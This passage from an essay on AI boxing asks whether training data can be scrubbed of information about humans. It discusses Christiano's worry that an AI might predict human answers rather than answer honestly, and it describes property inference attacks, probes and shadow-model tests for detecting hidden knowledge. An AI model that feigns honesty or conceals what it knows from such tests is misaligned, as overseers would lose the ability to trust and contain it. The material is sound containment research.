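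Blevins and Quigley built a classifier that guessed a molecule's author from its structure, and their results give a rough idea of how much the choice reveals. The log-loss, a standard error score, was 7.53 for a baseline that used only how often each author appeared, and 3.66 for the classifier. The difference is about 5.6 bits per molecule, roughly four times the limit for the entire corpus under an epsilon of 1. These bits help identify one human chemist among 1,815, and don't directly distinguish humans from other species. But octopus chemists would have different diseases to treat, so they would presumably differ from human chemists more than human chemists differ from each other.

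The guarantee is even harder to give for data about human technology and economics. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* adopted Davidad's condition, claimed that developers could meet it without losing performance, and suggested that the AI might still safely know about the human economy. One reader replied that these ideas contradict each other, since the chemical industry would look different if atoms obeyed the Bohr model, and so would the clothing industry if we lived underwater. To design a faster processor, an AI needs to know how present factories work and which tools are available, and it probably needs to discuss the trade-offs with people in English. The reader thought that at best a few very narrow parts of such work, perhaps some optimisation problems, would be the same in another universe. The post's author conceded that this might be a big concern but still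 wanted experiments on how much a restricted AI could do. The reader's objection seems correct, so the guarantee is available mostly for tasks very different from the ones people want an advanced AI to do.

### Christiano's objections

Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considered whether withholding such information could stop an AI trained to answer questions from predicting what a human would say instead of answering honestly. Either strategy can score well in training, but an AI that knew nothing about humans couldn't make that prediction. Christiano granted that hiding the information would defeat his specific arguments for why this failure is hard to avoid, but he still preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of humans.

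He thought some leakage was inevitable in practice, because the things people make reveal how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. The AI could use this knowledge to predict people's answers, and might settle on something between answering honestly and predicting what people would say. He wrote that moderate leakage might be fine but would make him quite uncomfortable. Training also leaks information, because the questions and the answers people accept already contain enough to infer how people see the world.

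Christiano also worried about "security through obscurity", meaning a plan that is safe only while a fixed set of facts stays hidden from a learner that keeps improving. This objection is weaker for data that meets the two-world bound, because the bound limits the evidence in the data, however capable the learner is. Games of Go wouldn't reveal human psychology even to a learner a thousand times more capable. But a corpus of real chemistry has no such bound, so a better learner may notice what earlier ones missed. His worry therefore applies to most of the data that would make a scientific AI useful.

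A reader suggested looking at ways to make an AI forget whatever it learns about a forbidden subject. Christiano replied that such schemes usually train the model until an adversary can't extract the secret from its internal states. The adversary must not already know the secret, or its success would show nothing about the model. Developers could draw a new value for an ordinary secret in each training run, but the facts about humans are fixed, and nobody can repeat the training in many worlds where humans are different.

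Developers could instead train the adversary to answer questions about humans, but it might then learn the answers itself rather than find them in the model. If they limited its time or computing power to prevent this, it might miss knowledge that the model had disguised. Christiano said he would still be interested to see whether any approach like this could work.

### Testing a trained model for knowledge of humans

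On a small scale, developers can create many versions of a dataset to compare. In a *property inference attack*, someone tries to learn a fact about a whole training dataset from the finished model. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) traces the idea back to attacks on much simpler programs. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), Huang, Yadav and colleagues tried such attacks on language models they had fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. Each dataset held 6,500 conversations, and the share of female patients was 30, 50 or 70 per cent.

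They tested several ways of estimating this share. One was to ask the model directly, and another was to have it write thousands of new conversations and count the women in them. For a third, they trained 35 to 42 *shadow models* on similar data with known shares of women, from 20 to 80 per cent. They recorded how often each shadow model used certain words, fitted a formula that predicted the share from those frequencies, and applied it to the model under attack. The table gives the range of average errors for one of the models, Llama 3, in percentage points.

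| Method | Model trained on whole conversations | Model trained only to give the doctor's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 4.0–18.0 | 4.9–19.9 |
| Counting women in generated conversations | 0.6–1.3 | 5.8–23.6 |
| Comparing word frequencies with shadow models | 2.5–5.8 | 7.3–10.7 |

The model's answers to direct questions were often far off, even when the text it generated revealed the share almost exactly. Asking a scrubbed learner whether it has makers would therefore be a poor test. For an older model trained only on the doctors' answers, one of the five most useful words was "reluctant", a word that no filter for references to women would include. The attack also depended on knowing the starting model. When Huang and colleagues built the shadow models from Llama 3 but attacked Llama 1, the error on models trained to give the doctors' answers rose from about 7 points to 20.

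Developers could run similar tests on scrubbed corpora, using differences between people. They could train some learners on papers from the 1970s and others on recent ones, or on papers from different countries, and check whether anyone can tell the finished models apart. They could also invent makers of various sizes and habits, have a program write artificial papers for each, and see what the learners reveal about them. These tests would measure how readily a learner absorbs traces of its makers. They can't measure what it has absorbed about traits that all humans share, because there is no real corpus without those traits to compare against.

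A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's internal numbers. Blevins and Quigley used similar classifiers to test how much their author guesses revealed about molecules. From the list of 1,815 probabilities alone, these classifiers predicted individual features of a molecule's structure with a typical score of about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. A success like this shows that the information is present, but not that a model uses it. A failure is harder to interpret because a different probe may find what the first one missed, as happened with the tweets from which Elazar and Goldberg had tried to remove race and gender.

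Training a probe also requires examples that differ in the fact it is meant to detect. Developers could train one to detect whether a passage concerns the unnamed organism of about 70 kilograms, because some passages in the corpus do and others don't. They couldn't train one this way to detect the belief that humans wrote the corpus, because they have no papers by other species for comparison. To guard against a probe that learns the facts by itself, they could run the same probe on a model trained only on random simulations. If the probe did much better on the model trained on the scrubbed corpus, the difference would probably come from the corpus.

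Another test would adapt Glarou and Jaggi's measure of how quickly a model makes up for missing text. Developers could copy the learner, train the copy on writing about people, and count how many tokens it needs to reach a given score on questions about human behaviour. If it needed far fewer than a comparison model, the scrubbed corpus must have given it a head start. The comparison model would need to know English and science equally well, or it might learn more slowly just because it has trouble with the language. That is hard to arrange, since English and science contain most of the suspected traces. Developers would also have to delete the copy afterwards.

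Repeating a test adds only limited assurance. If developers trained 40 learners on the same corpus and none showed any sign of a model of humans, they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 7 per cent of such learners would show such a sign on that test.
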